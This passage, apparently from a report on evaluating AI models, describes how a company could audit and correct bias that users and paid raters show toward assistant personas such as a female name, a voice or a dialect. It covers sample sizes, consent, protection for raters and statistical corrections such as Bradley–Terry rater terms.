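Statistical corrections for this problem aren't precise enough. Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic, estimate quality within each topic, and weight the topics by how often they occur in all conversations, rated or not. In simulations, versions of this method without outside information about response rates misestimated the true quality by 22 to 33 points. With rough information about response rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. Some of the error would be the same for both names and cancel, but the rest could still hide a 3-point gap.

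A better approach is for the company to pick conversations at random and ask those users for a rating. If rating is easy enough that about half respond, the company would need only about 5,900 requests per group. People who answer a request may judge differently from people who volunteer, so the company should analyse both sets of ratings. The volunteered ratings show what enters the training data, and the requested ones come closer to showing what users in general think.

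Companies could also use behaviour that occurs more often than ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model check developers' follow-up messages for signs of pleasure or annoyance, which it found after about 8 percent of messages. The research tool's developers used clicks on links, which occurred in at least 15 percent of one type of report. Both signals are risky in a persona audit. At the travel agency, customers wrote with less emotion to agents with female names, so a difference in tone could reflect how people talk to women rather than how satisfied they are.

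### After the first answer

A name can also change what users write, which can change the answers they get. To rule this out, the company can hide the name until the user has sent a first message and count only ratings of the first answer.

Using only ratings of first answers requires many more conversations. Conversations with Google's coding assistant averaged 5.7 user messages. If ratings are spread evenly over the answers, only about one in six will be for a first answer, and the number of conversations needed rises from 294,000 to almost 1.7 million.

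The company can also let the conversations run and measure the divergence afterwards by giving paid raters a random sample with all names removed. Suppose users rated Emily's answers 3 points lower and the paid raters scored them 2 points lower. Then about 2 points of the gap came from worse conversations, and about 1 point came from how users judged them. The split is rough because paid raters and users may value different things.

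The comparison is harder for speech. Broukhim and colleagues had new people score answers from PRISM conversations. Those who read the answers gave about the same average score as the original users, but those who listened to them scored them 7 points higher.

### Consent and deception

Both audits work only if participants don't know their purpose. For paid raters, the concealment can be mild. The company can state in the consent form that it is studying how presentation affects ratings and that assistants' names may vary, without mentioning gender. It explains the rest afterwards and lets raters withdraw their data. Calling a chatbot Emily involves little deception if raters know it is a chatbot. Telling them that a woman wrote the answer would be a more serious deception, and the audit doesn't require it.

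The bigger risk to raters is to their jobs. A company that keeps a table of each worker's estimated prejudice will be tempted to act on it, and the calculations above show that doing so would often punish the wrong people. The audit team should promise in advance that individual estimates won't affect anyone's pay or employment, and should not give managers access to them.

Users haven't signed up for a study. Companies routinely test names, colours and wording on them without asking, and a name doesn't affect the help they get as long as the model never sees it. But the results could reveal something sensitive about a person, such as a tendency to mark women down. The company should analyse only group averages, exclude conversations in which someone is in distress, and let people opt out of product experiments. It should also ask an ethics board to review the plan, as Broukhim and colleagues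 did for their study, which the university approved as minimal-risk research.

A bad imitation of a dialect can insult the people who encounter it. Speakers of the dialect should therefore write or approve the answers before anyone else sees them, and a company shouldn't assign a dialect at random to users who haven't asked for one.

### What to do about a bias

The simplest remedy is to hide the cue. If raters mark Emily's answers down, the company can stop showing them her name, which costs almost nothing and removes both the fixed penalty and the interactions. Hiding the cue works less well for voices. The company could give raters a transcript, but that would remove most of what makes a spoken answer good or bad along with the bias. When Broukhim and colleagues had people judge the same 100 pairs of answers as text and as speech, the two groups preferred the same answer in only 53 pairs.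 Dialect can't be hidden without hiding the answer itself, and the name can't be hidden from users, who have to see which product they are using.

If the cue has to stay, the company can give both answers in a comparison the same persona, which cancels a fixed penalty, or assign personas at random. Random assignment breaks the link between the persona and features such as warmth, so bias against women doesn't teach the reward model to penalize warmth. It requires extra recordings for voices and adds a little noise. Neither approach removes a penalty that depends on the combination of persona and answer content.

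The third option is to leave the ratings alone and correct for the bias in the analysis. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), in which clinicians judged answers to mental health questions, shows how this can work. The researchers added two numbers for each clinician to the Bradley–Terry model to capture how that person used the scale. They estimated these numbers along with the quality of the answers, then left them out when calculating the final preferences. They limited the size of these numbers so that the correction wouldn't erase real differences of opinion.

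A company could add a persona term in the same way, with an individual adjustment for each rater. These adjustments must be the shrunken ones, because correcting a rater by the full 16 points when the best guess is 2 would add far more error than it removed.

A correction also goes out of date when the raters, the names, the rating scale or the mix of questions change, and a company changes all of these often. Repeating the 700-rater audit every quarter would cost about $37,000 a year in crowdworkers' wages, so a company would probably use it only for cues that it can't hide or randomize.
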